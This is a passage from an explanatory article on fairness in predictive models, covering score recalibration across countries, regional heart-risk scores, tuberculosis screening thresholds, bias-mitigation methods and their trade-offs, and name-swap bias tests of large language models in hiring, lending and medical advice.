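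If the lender did not correct the scores and kept approving everyone above 0.50, it would accept people whose chance of repaying was as low as 22%. To approve only those more likely to repay than not, it would need a threshold of 0.78 on the uncorrected scores. For a yes-or-no decision, correcting the scores and moving the threshold lead to the same approvals. The correction matters more when the lender uses the score itself, for example to set interest rates.

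The conflict between fairness criteria reappears here. If the lender used its model unchanged, the two countries would be like groups A and B in the running example. Error rates would be equal, but approved borrowers would default more often in the new country. Correcting the scores would restore calibration, but if the lender kept the same threshold in both countries, it would approve a smaller share of the good risks in the new one.

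### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that people who repay have the same mix of characteristics in both countries, and that the same is true of people who default. Statisticians call this assumption label shift. It fails if, say, a steady salary is a good sign of repayment in one country, but most reliable borrowers in the other are farmers or traders without one.

*Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) describes how to use the area under the curve (AUC) to test whether only the base rate differs between two countries. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen good risk scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. If only the base rate differs, the AUC must be the same in both countries. A clear difference in AUC therefore shows that something else differs, but equal AUCs don't prove that only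 the base rate does.

The formula also can't improve a poor ranking, because it adjusts everyone's score without changing their order. In *MASH-Bench* (2026), a study of models that classify the risk of mass shootings, the models identified none of the highest-risk cases in data from a new source. Giving them the true base rates made no difference, because their scores carried no useful information about those cases.

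A lender entering a country may not know the base rate. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) is one of several papers on estimating it from the scores of new applicants, before any outcomes are known. In the simplest version, a lender that normally approves 80% of good risks and 20% of bad ones finds that it is approving 38% of applicants in the new country. If $q$ is the base rate, then

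$$0.8q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.38, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = 0.30.$$

But this relies on the same assumption. If the model recognised only 60% of good risks in the new country, a base rate of 45% would also produce 38% approvals. Lending to a random sample of applicants would measure the base rate directly. Estimating a rate near 30% to within 5 points would take about 320 loans, and roughly 225 of those borrowers would default, which is another reason to keep the loans very small.

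### Heart disease: one score, four regions

European doctors already use a score with regional base rates. SCORE2 estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years from age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol. Its developers used data on 677,684 people and then adjusted the score for four groups of countries, ranging from low to very high risk. According to *Risk estimation for the primary prevention of cardiovascular disease*, this adjustment required only aggregate data on disease rates and risk factors. *Estimation of recurrent atherosclerotic cardiovascular event risk* describes a similar adjustment to SMART2, a related score for patients who already have heart disease. The adjustment multiplies the underlying risk by one constant for each region.

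In *Beyond SCORE2*, Brie, Mornoș and colleagues (2026) accept that adjusting risk estimates by region is necessary but criticise its effect on individuals. Two people with identical measurements can have estimated risks that differ by a factor of 3.5 to 4 because they live in different regions. A 55-year-old with an estimated risk of 8% in Romania might have an estimate of about 2% in a low-risk country. European guidelines set the high-risk threshold at 5% for this age group, so this person would count as high-risk only in Romania. About 3.15 million Romanians live elsewhere in the EU, and their estimates change when they move.

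The new estimate may be right, since a migrant's diet and medical care may change too. But a country's average can't show how much any one person has changed. Brie and colleagues propose keeping SCORE2 as a starting point and adding individual evidence, such as a blood test and artery scans. Nobody has yet validated their method on patients. A lender could similarly accept migrants' repayment records from abroad instead of relying on the new country's base rate.

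### Comparing the designs

Recalibration is one of several ways to adapt a system to different countries. The table shows what each one requires and how a designer can tell that it isn't working.

| Design | Data needed | Main cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model and one threshold | Enough outcomes to test the model in each country | Poor service in countries unlike the training data | AUC or calibration is worse in some countries |
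| Local thresholds | Outcomes for people on both sides of the threshold | A study in each country, repeated after updates | Finding most good risks means accepting most bad ones |
| Local recalibration | The local base rate or a sample of outcomes | People's scores change when they move | AUC differs from the original country's |
| Fine-tuned or separate models | Hundreds of local outcomes at least, with enough from each group | More models to maintain and audit | Results are good on training data but poor on new applicants |
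| Training for the worst-served group | Group or country labels for the training data | Less accurate predictions for everyone else | One group's error barely falls while the others' rise |
| Calibration across overlapping groups | Outcomes for many combinations of characteristics | Large datasets, and sensitive data if groups depend on them | Predictions get worse on data held back from training |

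A single model for everyone can learn from all the data. *Context matters for fairness* (2022) compared models that predict Americans' incomes and found that one trained on the whole country did better in new places than local models did. Its accuracy still fell by different amounts for different racial groups. A model that passes a fairness test in one place may also fail it in another. *Retiring Adult* (2021) moved models between US states and found unpredictable effects on accuracy and equal opportunity, even when the models had first been corrected to satisfy equal opportunity in their home state.

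Software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays gives each image a score, and health workers send people whose images score above a threshold for a sputum test. The standard advice is to set this threshold locally, and the World Health Organization recommends studies to set it for each population. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* calls the choice of threshold a programme decision because it depends on local priorities and testing capacity as well as on how common the disease is.

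Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, studied a computer-aided detection program on 52,835 people in Uganda. They estimated that the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5 would catch 79.1% of cases and wrongly flag 5.2% of people without the disease, while a threshold of 0.1 would catch 89.9% but wrongly flag 16.4%. In a South African survey they cite, a threshold of 0.18 caught 90% of cases.

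Sung and colleagues didn't test people with scores below 0.1, so they lacked outcomes for this group, just as a lender never sees whether rejected applicants would have repaid. They assumed that 0.1% of the group had tuberculosis. If the true figure were 0.3%, the manufacturer's threshold would catch only 65.6% of cases. One threshold per country can also be too crude. Among people aged 40 and over, a 2% chance of a positive test corresponded to a score of 0.53 for men and 0.89 for women. Thresholds that varied by age and sex caught slightly more cases (76.9% against 75.0%) for the same number of false alarms.

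Local thresholds also go out of date. *Early user perspectives on using computer-aided detection software* reports that the best threshold differed between versions of the same program. A lender that sets thresholds by country alone usually avoids the legal problems of setting them by ethnicity.

**Fine-tuned and separate models** become necessary when a model no longer ranks people accurately. *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals* (Yang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) took a British model that detected COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs and tested it at two hospitals in Vietnam. Between 4% and 12% of the British patients had the disease, compared with 65% to 75% of the Vietnamese patients. The AUC was about 0.8 in Britain but little better than chance in Vietnam. At the hospital in Ho Chi Minh City, the model flagged 91% of patients with COVID-19 and 86% of those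 without it, so adjusting for the base rate could not have fixed the model.

The researchers then compared a model trained only on local patients with the British model after fine-tuning (further training) on the same patients.

| AUC | Ho Chi Minh City | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| British model, unchanged | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| New local model | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| British model, fine-tuned locally | 0.71 | 0.65 |

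Fine-tuning was clearly better than training a new model in one city and no better in the other. Both methods used no more than about 730 local patients and still beat the unchanged British model, which had been trained on more than 115,000, but none of the results was good. The patients differed in more than nationality. The Vietnamese patients were in intensive care at hospitals for infectious diseases, so those without COVID-19 often had illnesses that resembled it. Some records also seemed to use the wrong units. Yang and colleagues lacked the demographic data to check whether fine-tuning helped all groups equally. A lender would have to check this before relying on fine-tuning.

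By contrast, *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings* (Yang, Soltan and Clifton, 2022) found that a similar model moved between four British hospital groups worked well enough for clinical use even without changes. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* found that ten other models also continued to work well at new British hospitals but did poorly on data from abroad. A model's success at new hospitals in one country is therefore weak evidence that it will work in another.

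**Training for the worst-served group** minimises the error of whichever group has the highest error. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a small country has little influence on the model. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) studies this method, which is the technical counterpart of giving priority to the worst-off. The method can fail when a large neural network memorises its training data, because every group's error then looks small until the model is used on new cases. The paper finds that the method needs strong regularisation, meaning limits that discourage memorising.

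The method also works badly if one group's records are much less reliable than the others', as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out. Suppose one model is wrong about 10% of applicants in country X and 25% in country Y, and another is wrong about 20% in X and 24% in Y. The method prefers the second model, which doubles the error rate in X to lower it by one percentage point in Y. If Y's records are full of mistakes, even that improvement may not be real, and the lender would do better to spend its money on correcting the records.

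### Calibration across many overlapping groups

A score can be right for a group as a whole and wrong for smaller groups within it, as the earlier example of men and women in group B showed. Multicalibration requires the score to be accurate for every group on a list, at every level of the score, even if the groups overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), which introduced the idea, shows that a designer can add it to any model with almost no loss of accuracy.

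Companies made little use of multicalibration until recently. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to slow algorithms, the risk of making predictions worse, and the need to define every group in advance, which is hard when laws and policies keep changing. The paper's method, developed at Meta, needs only a list of characteristics, such as age and country. It adds the model's score to each person's data and trains a set of decision trees to find where the scores are too high or too low. It then corrects the scores and repeats the process, because a correction for one group can create an error for another. It stops when predictions no longer improve on data held back from training.

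On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced the error in calibration across groups by 56% on average, compared with 10% for a common method that calibrates the population as a whole. The advantage was much smaller on short lists of groups chosen in advance, where MCGrad reduced the error by 54% and an older multicalibration method reduced it by 51%. Meta also tried MCGrad on 27 models in live use, and 24 performed significantly better than with their previous calibration. Those trials measured prediction quality, so they show that the method is practical but not that users in every country got fairer results.

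In another test on 120 of Meta's models, predictions improved for 89% but got worse for some of the rest. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the failures and found that most came from mistakes in setting up the data, such as training on one population and testing on another. A lender would make the same mistake if it calibrated its scores in ten countries and then used them in an eleventh.

Small groups remain a problem for multicalibration. Tax and colleagues measure the strength of the statistical evidence for miscalibration, which is weaker in groups with fewer people. Other things being equal, an error of 20 points for 1% of applicants counts no more than an error of 2 points for everyone. Holding data back for a separate calibration step is also a greater loss in a small country, where data is scarce. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites experiments in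 which it was sometimes better to use all the data for training and rely on ordinary calibration. Multicalibration also does not resolve the conflict between calibration and equal error rates.

### A starting point for the lender

The lender could start with one shared model and measure its AUC in each country, overall and for each group. Where the AUC stays high, recalibrating to the local base rate takes little work and is probably enough. Where it falls, the lender needs better local data and a fine-tuned model, or a separate model if the available records are too different. Multicalibration suits countries with plenty of data, while worst-group training makes sense only if the countries' records are about equally reliable.

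Every local adjustment adds more checking. With 20 countries and five groups in each, the lender has 100 sets of error rates to examine, and an update to the shared model can change all of them.

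## Correcting the data, the training or the decision rule

If the model fails the chosen criterion in some country, the lender can change the data the model learns from, the way it learns, or the rule that turns its scores into decisions. Some of these methods require the lender to know each new applicant's group, which the law often prohibits.

### Reweighing the training data

Reweighing makes some past records count for more than others during training. Narla traces the method to a 2012 paper by Kamiran and Calders. Each record gets a weight that depends on its group $g$ and outcome $y$:

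$$w(g,y)=\frac{P(G=g)\,P(Y=y)}{P(G=g,\,Y=y)}.$$

Each record's weight is the share of records that would have its group and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the share that actually do. Of the lender's 2,000 applicants, 50% belong to group A, 45% would repay, and 30% both belong to group A and would repay. Applicants in group A who would repay therefore get a weight of $0.5 \times 0.45 / 0.3 = 0.75$.

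| | Records | Weight | Weighted records |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, would repay | 600 | 0.75 | 450 |
| A, would not | 400 | 1.375 | 550 |
| B, would repay | 300 | 1.5 | 450 |
| B, would not | 700 | 0.786 | 550 |

Both groups now have a weighted base rate of 45%, so the model no longer learns that belonging to group B is in itself a sign of default.

However, equal base rates in the training data don't guarantee equal approval rates. Suppose the lender knows whether each applicant has always paid their rent on time, which is true of 80% of good risks and 20% of bad ones in each group. With the original data, a model using only this fact and the applicant's group would give reliable rent-payers a score of 86% in group A and 63% in group B. With the reweighted data, it would give them 77% in both groups, and everyone else 17%. If the threshold is 50%, no decision changes, and the lender still approves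 56% of group A and 38% of group B.

If the threshold is 70%, the original scores would exclude everyone in group B, while the scores after reweighing would let in 380 people. But only 63% of those people would repay, not the predicted 77%, so the lender has given up calibration. That may be reasonable if past lenders wrongly marked people in group B as defaulters, but if the records are right, the lender will make riskier loans than it realises.

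Engineers can get much the same effect by copying or deleting records. Neither method requires knowing a new applicant's group, provided that group isn't one of the model's inputs. Engineers can also alter the features so that they reveal less about group membership. This may mean altering new applicants' data too, which can require knowing their group.

### Building fairness into the training

Ordinary training looks for the model settings $\theta$ that minimise a measure of error, $L(\theta)$. A designer can add a constraint that excludes any solution with too large a gap. For equal opportunity, the problem becomes

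$$\min_\theta L(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\text{TPR}_A(\theta) - \text{TPR}_B(\theta)| \le \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, tried a constraint of this kind with a tolerance of 0.0001, or practically zero. They warn that such constraints often make it hard for the computer to find the best solution.

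Alternatively, the designer can add a penalty and minimise $L(\theta) + \lambda \times \text{gap}$. Suppose one model has an error rate of 20% and a gap of 12 points, and another has an error rate of 21% and a gap of 2 points. The totals are $20 + 12\lambda$ and $21 + 2\lambda$, so the second model has the lower total when $\lambda$ is above 0.1. The penalty sets how much accuracy the designer will give up to reduce the gap by one point, whereas a constraint sets the largest acceptable gap, however much accuracy is lost.

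Adversarial debiasing trains two models against each other. One predicts repayment, and the other, the adversary, predicts the applicant's group from the first model's output. Training penalises the first model whenever the adversary succeeds. If the adversary can do no better than chance, the repayment predictions carry no information about the group, which amounts to demographic parity. To aim for equalised odds instead, the designer also gives the adversary each applicant's actual repayment outcome.

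All these methods need group labels for past borrowers, but the trained model can usually run without knowing a new applicant's group. It may meet the constraint by relying on features that stand in for the group. For example, raising scores in certain postcodes can have much the same effect as lowering the threshold for group members who live there, but it will also help their neighbours from other groups.

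### Changing the decision rule

The simplest way to correct a finished model is to set a different threshold for each group. To achieve equal opportunity, the lender lowers the threshold for the group with the lower true positive rate, raises it for the other group, or does both.

Many public programmes can help only a fixed number of people. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) describes how to set thresholds for such programmes. The designer ranks the people in each group by score and works out, for each person, what share of the group's true cases the programme would reach if it helped everyone down to that person. The designer then merges the lists, from the lowest share to the highest, and takes people from the top until the places run out. This gives each group the same true positive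 rate. A programme with 100 places might give 75 to Black people and 25 to white people.

Equalised odds is harder to achieve because the lender has to match both the true positive rate and the false positive rate across groups. The standard method comes from Hardt and colleagues. Lowering a group's threshold raises both rates, and plotting one against the other gives a curve. By choosing at random between two thresholds, the lender can also reach any point on the straight line between their points on the curve. Each group therefore has a region of achievable results, and the lender picks the lowest-cost point where the regions overlap.

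Suppose that in a new country the model approves 90% of the 600 good risks in group A but only 70% of the 300 in group B, along with 20% of the bad risks in each. Suppose also that it answers only yes or no, so the lender can't move a threshold. A lottery can't make the model better at recognising good risks in group B, so the method makes it worse at recognising them in group A. The lender ignores the model for two-sevenths of group A, chosen at random, and approves one in five of those people by lot. The true positive rate for group A becomes

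$$\tfrac{5}{7} \times 90\% + \tfrac{2}{7} \times 20\% = 70\%,$$

and the false positive rate stays at 20%.

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, explain that exact equality can force a lender to randomise decisions for every group but one. In their example, allowing a gap of 5 points removed the need to randomise. Another method, reject-option classification, changes only the model's least certain decisions, in favour of the disadvantaged group.

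A lender that needs calibrated scores can't use the method of Hardt and colleagues, because it breaks calibration. It could instead equalise one type of error by withholding information at random, as described earlier. Pleiss and colleagues tested this on three datasets. In predictions of income, it gave men and women who earned over \$50,000 equally accurate scores on average, but widened the gap among those who earned less. In predictions of heart disease, it did little harm, because the two age groups' errors were already nearly equal. It was impossible with COMPAS, because matching the average score of Black defendants who did not reoffend would have made the scores for white defendants less informative than giving every white defendant the same number.

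### Which methods need to know an applicant's group

| Method | Needs each new applicant's group? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing or resampling | No, unless the model uses it | Decisions can remain unequal |
| Constraint or penalty | Usually not | The model may rely on proxies |
| Adversarial debiasing | Usually not | Accuracy can fall sharply |
| Group thresholds | Yes | People with equal scores get different decisions |
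| Randomised equalised odds | Yes | Chance decides some cases |
| Withholding calibrated scores | Yes | Scores become less accurate for one group |

Every method in the table needs group labels for at least a sample of past cases. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) lists twelve ways of correcting a model after training, and nine of them also need each new person's group label. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) offers a way to replace that label with a second model's estimate, based on the person's other data. The lender would then be relying on labels that are sometimes wrong, and a court might not see much difference between using someone's ethnicity and using a guess at it.

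So the methods that correct decisions most directly are those that the laws described earlier are most likely to forbid.

### Early evidence from public programmes

Many researchers assumed that fairness would cost a lot of accuracy. Rodolfa and colleagues tested this on four problems:

- choosing 500 people in Johnson County, Kansas, for mental health support that might keep them out of jail;
- choosing 500 apartment buildings and similar properties in San Jose, California, for safety inspections;
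- choosing 10,000 pupils in El Salvador for help to stay in school;
- choosing 1,000 American school fundraising projects for advice.

Without correction, the model's true positive rate in Kansas was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and in El Salvador the disparity between pupils old for their year and the rest reached 250%. The researchers set thresholds for each group using one period's data and tested them on a later period. This mostly closed the gaps, and the positive predictive value changed by less than one percentage point in all four programmes.

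The researchers suggest that losses were small because each programme could help only a few people. Most groups still have plenty of true cases just above and below a high threshold, so a programme can swap one person for another without losing much. They expect larger losses where a programme reaches further down the list, or where the data predict the outcome much less well for one group. A lender that approves 38% or 56% of applicants reaches further down the list, so its losses may be larger.

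Lamba and colleagues compared several methods on the same four problems, and only those that used separate thresholds removed the gaps consistently. Deleting the protected attribute helped somewhat in two programmes, made no difference in San Jose and made the Kansas model slightly less fair. Resampling and training constraints worked in only some programmes.

They also tried training many models and choosing one that was accurate and fair. This is probably the safest correction under American law, because nobody's score depends on their group, but it usually reduced positive predictive value considerably. In a separate test of the Kansas programme, Rodolfa and colleagues found a significant racial gap in every model they had trained, so they had no fair model to choose.

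### The largest comparison of methods

Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons were biased against threshold methods. A more complicated method could look better because it started from a more accurate model, or because it left part of the gap between groups in place while the threshold method had to remove all of it.

To separate these effects, they invented "unprocessing", which means choosing the group thresholds that make a model as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. They did this for every model, including those trained to be fair, to show how much predictive information each model's scores contained. They then took the most accurate model and adjusted its thresholds to reach every level of fairness, from no correction to equal error rates.

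"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" compared ways of making models fairer, using 11,000 models and six datasets, mostly from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. At every level of fairness, a model whose decision thresholds were adjusted for each group was at least as accurate as any other, within the margin of error. Adjusting thresholds also took much less computation than the alternatives. One popular method of training for fairness took about ten times as long as training an ordinary model.

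The other methods can still be useful. On three of the five census datasets, the most accurate underlying model came from a fairness method, which had apparently found better scores. The theoretical explanation for the result also may not hold everywhere. Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that adjusting thresholds is nearly optimal if the original scores are close to the best possible, which modern methods can often achieve on tables of data. Cruz and Hardt didn't test images or text, and all their data came from the United States. Their software returns only yes-or-no decisions, according to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias mitigation methods, so a lender couldn't use its output to set interest rates.

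### What later studies found

Several later studies support the case for correcting a model after training. The method in *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) adjusts a finished model's predictions, and its results matched those of training-time methods almost exactly. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compared methods on models trained with synthetic data, which organisations use to protect privacy. Corrections after training were the most reliable, though the one meant to preserve calibration gave erratic results.

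Combining methods seems to add little. In an experiment in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026), correcting a model both during and after training generally performed somewhere between the two methods used alone.

Other results are less favourable to thresholds. *FairRF* found in its experiments that which established method worked best depended on the fairness criterion. Reweighing with a simple model was best for demographic parity, a correction after training was best for the average gap in error rates, and none was clearly best for equal opportunity.

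*Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test. It applied seven bias mitigation methods to 44 datasets, split by different protected attributes into 136 scenarios, and trained 5,440 models. No method was consistently best, and many corrections changed fairness or accuracy by 0.01 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the better methods had serious drawbacks. Adversarial debiasing often greatly reduced accuracy, and a method that rewrites the training data sometimes failed to produce a usable model.

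This shows that a designer who downloads a standard tool and runs it once can't count on a particular result. It doesn't refute Cruz and Hardt, because Simson and colleagues didn't give every method an equally good underlying model. Every method's performance consistently depended on how easily a person's group could be inferred from their other data. That varies between countries, so a method that works well in one may work poorly in another.

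Programmers' choices don't closely follow this evidence. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) examined projects on GitHub and found that 44.8% used training-time methods, 37.9% corrected the data and 17.2% corrected the output. Legal limits on group thresholds may partly explain this.

### When a correction does harm

In September 2026 Narla published an evaluation of one threshold method, from the free toolkit Fairlearn, in eight settings that included criminal justice, lending, health and education. The correction narrowed large gaps once Narla dealt with very small groups and poorly chosen thresholds. But when two groups' selection rates differed by less than 5 percentage points, correcting for demographic parity widened the gap in 3 of 4 cases. With farm loans, one model's gap rose from 0.9 points to 3.1. Four cases from two lending datasets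 are weak evidence for a general rule, but they are a good reason to measure the gap before correcting it.

The loss of accuracy varied widely. Three models that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam began with racial gaps of 33 to 34 points, and the correction reduced all three gaps to less than 1.5 points. Two of the models lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy, while the third lost only one. On the COMPAS and census data, accuracy fell by at most 3.5 points.

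These figures probably overstate how much performance is lost by making the models fairer. The software chose thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy, which gives each outcome equal weight however rare it is, whereas the original models used an ordinary threshold. Some of the loss therefore came from changing the goal, and Narla did not measure how much.

A small loss of accuracy also doesn't mean that nothing else got worse. Rodolfa and colleagues measured only the positive predictive value and the gap they were trying to close. Elzayn and Goldin found that corrections mostly exchanged one kind of unfairness for another, both on COMPAS and on standard datasets about income, credit and bank marketing. Their tests on the standard datasets covered reweighing, training constraints and corrections after training.

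Even the two conditions of equalised odds can conflict. Elzayn and Goldin trained a model on the COMPAS data with a penalty on the racial gap in average scores among people who reoffended. As they raised the penalty, the gap among people who did not reoffend reversed, so that the other group had the higher scores. On some of their other datasets, the same penalty narrowed both gaps.

### Levelling down

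In the example where the model approves 90% of good risks in group A and 70% in group B, lowering group A's rate to 70% achieves equalised odds but reduces group A's approved good risks from 540 to 420. The lender refuses 120 more people who would have repaid, and no additional loans go to group B.

The results are worse on other measures. The share of declined applicants who would have repaid rises from 16% to 36% in group A and stays at 14% in group B. The mean squared error of the decisions rises from 0.149 to 0.185, so total unfairness grows by nearly a quarter.

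Something similar happened in Narla's evaluation to a model trained on data from the American company Lending Club. The model predicted that borrowers in the lowest quarter of incomes would default 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. After the correction, the ratio was 0.97, close to equality. But the model had initially predicted default for less than 4% of borrowers, and it now predicted default for about 40% in every income group, when only 20% of borrowers actually defaulted. A lender that followed these predictions would turn away far more poor borrowers than before. As with the accuracy figures, part of this change came from the software's different goal.

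*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* explains that the most profitable way to satisfy predictive parity is sometimes to reject the best candidates from a small group. Suppose 60% of approved borrowers in a large group repay, while a small group has 50 applicants with a 90% chance of repaying and 50 with a 60% chance. The lender can equalize the repayment rates by approving only the weaker half of the small group, which may cost it less than raising its standards for the large one.

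Levelling down means making the better-served group worse off without benefiting anyone else. If a programme has 500 places, taking a place from one group isn't levelling down, because someone in another group gets it. The same is true of a lender with limited capital if it lends the money to group B instead, but not if it just makes fewer loans.

### Ways to help the worse-served group

The lender could instead raise group B's true positive rate to 90% by lowering the threshold enough to approve 60 more applicants who would repay. If 30% of the applicants just below the threshold would repay, the lender would have to make 200 more loans to reach those 60 people, and the other 140 borrowers would default.

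Better information could achieve the same result with less harm. Pleiss and colleagues recommend collecting more data or finding more informative features for the group with the higher error. The lender might add rent payments, loans repaid in another country, or repayments that women made on loans in a relative's name. In the best case, the lender could use these records to identify the 60 good risks without adding any bad ones.

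| | Good risks approved, A | Good risks approved, B | Bad loans, A | Bad loans, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 540 | 210 | 80 | 140 |
| Lower A's rate by lot | 420 | 210 | 80 | 140 |
| Lower B's threshold | 540 | 270 | 80 | 280 |
| Better records for B | 540 | 270 | 80 | 140 |

The last three rows all give equal true positive rates but affect people very differently. If the lender lowers the threshold, it can reduce the harm by starting these borrowers on small loans.

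Collecting better records takes time and money, and it may not improve predictions, because Group B's incomes might be so unstable that no record predicts repayment well. A pilot study of a few hundred applicants could show whether the new information separates good risks from bad ones before the lender pays to collect it everywhere.

A separate model for group B is another option if there is enough data. In Kansas, Rodolfa and colleagues chose the best model for each ethnic group, but this was less effective at closing the gap for Hispanic people than adjusting the thresholds of a single model. Hispanic people made up about 11% of the population studied, and the researchers think that some models looked good for this small group only by chance. When they resampled the data so that the Hispanic share was above 20%, the two approaches performed about equally well.

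To prevent levelling down, the lender can add a rule that no correction may lower any group's true positive rate by more than, say, 2 percentage points. If no solution satisfies both this rule and the fairness criterion, the lender needs better information or has to decide openly whom to make worse off.

### A practical order

The lender should first train the most accurate model it can and check whether the gap is large enough to need correcting. If it is, the lender can use past data to work out what separate thresholds would achieve, even in a country where it can't use them on real applicants. Cruz and Hardt's findings suggest that this result is close to the best available combination of accuracy and equal error rates. If a lawful method, such as reweighing or a training constraint, comes near it, the lender has little reason to look for a more elaborate one. If even separate thresholds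 would reduce accuracy too much, the scores are probably too poor, and the lender should spend its money on better data.

The lender should choose these thresholds using records that the model did not learn from. In Narla's evaluation, one model that predicted students' maths results had a gap of 23.5 points between the sexes. The gap grew to 36.3 points on new students when the thresholds were chosen on the training data, but fell to 0.7 when they were chosen on separate data.

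## General-purpose language and image models

The corrections described so far suit a model with one task, such as deciding on loans. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes text in response to almost any request, or prompt. One of the bank's customers might ask it to explain a contract, another to edit an email and a third to name a shop. None of these answers selects or rejects anyone, so there is no selection rate to compare. There are also no error rates or base rate, because no later event shows whether an edited email was a true or a false positive. The developer rarely knows which groups its users belong to, and other companies build the model into products it never sees.

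### The argument that a general model cannot be fair

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, argue that none of the main fairness frameworks extends to general-purpose language models. Unawareness, for example, requires leaving out information about groups. Engineers can delete the column for sex from a table of borrowers, but ordinary text contains information about groups throughout. If a story says that Alice had an easy trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal, deleting "Portugal" also removes the explanation for why her trip was easy. Language models can also guess a writer's age, sex and location from their writing.

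Group fairness criteria compare rates between groups within a specific population, but a general-purpose model isn't tied to one. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Lechner and others that, apart from trivial cases, no model can be fair on every population it might be used on. Individual fairness requires a measure of how similar two cases are, and nobody has one that works for uses as different as loan applications and fairy tales.

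Developers could try to remove sensitive information from the model, but information that is irrelevant to one use can be essential to another. Sex shouldn't affect a loan decision, but a medical assistant may need to know that a patient is pregnant. Removing everything that is sensitive in at least one use would leave a model of little use for any task.

Models that are fair separately can also be unfair when a company combines them. Suppose applicants must pass two models, one that checks their documents and one that checks their income, and each model passes half of group A and half of group B. If both models pass the same people in group A but different people in group B, half of group A gets through and nobody in group B does.

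Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that this argument, unlike the theorems about unequal base rates, is not a mathematical proof. It still gives good reason to think that no developer can certify a model as fair for every use. A bank can still check the model for its own use, and Anthis and colleagues recommend tests for specific contexts.

*LangFair* (2025) is a software package that tests a model with the prompts a company actually uses. A company's instructions change how the model responds, so a test without them doesn't represent the product. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that each test state the prompt's purpose and the expected level of fairness. For example, the bank might require its assistant to explain a refusal equally fully to customers from every group. Someone still has to write such a requirement for each use,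 and a general model has more uses than anyone can list.

### Changing the name in a prompt

The commonest test gives a model the same application twice, changes only the name, and counts how often the answer changes. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did this with invented applicants for real American job adverts. They asked 14 models whether to call each applicant for a first interview, using 24,024 pairs with one typically white name and one typically Black name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. In every other pair it treated both alike, so the gap is

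$$\frac{953 - 443}{24{,}024} = 2.1 \text{ percentage points}.$$

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Most favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, but GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap. A company that had corrected the 2023 model in favour of Black applicants could therefore have created a new gap by upgrading.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. After correction for multiple tests, none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting between Black and white names was about 0.2 points. The test could still have missed a small penalty when models ranked several loan applicants or patients together.

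An applicant's place in the list mattered at least as much as any measured group difference. The first person listed gained about a tenth of a place in the ranking. A lender that shows a model several applications at once should therefore shuffle them, or ask about one at a time.

The models often detected that they were being tested. When the applications in a list were identical apart from the names, the models ranked them equal every time and, when asked, usually described the request as a test of fairness. But they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't show a hidden preference. Vohra and Ravikiran got more informative results by mixing applications of different quality, which looks more like real use.

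A test of medical advice gave a similar result. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 24 configurations of 17 models on 56 cases of patients in pain, changing only the patient's race and sex or a name that suggested them. None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction. However, the share of answers that gave the same white male patient the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations. A hospital's choice of model and settings could therefore affect patients far more than any racial gap the study detected. The evidence is also less precise for opioid decisions than for the models' ratings of pain severity. Their smaller first study, of four models, could not rule out gaps of about 20 points in opioid decisions.

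Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, which makes a swap test harder to interpret. Young and Matthews cite a medical system that changed its action in 8.7% of repeated runs. If changing the name altered 10% of that system's decisions, nearly all of those changes could be due to chance. A tester should therefore repeat the unchanged prompt first. The tester should also use several names for each group, because a single name may also suggest an age or a social class.

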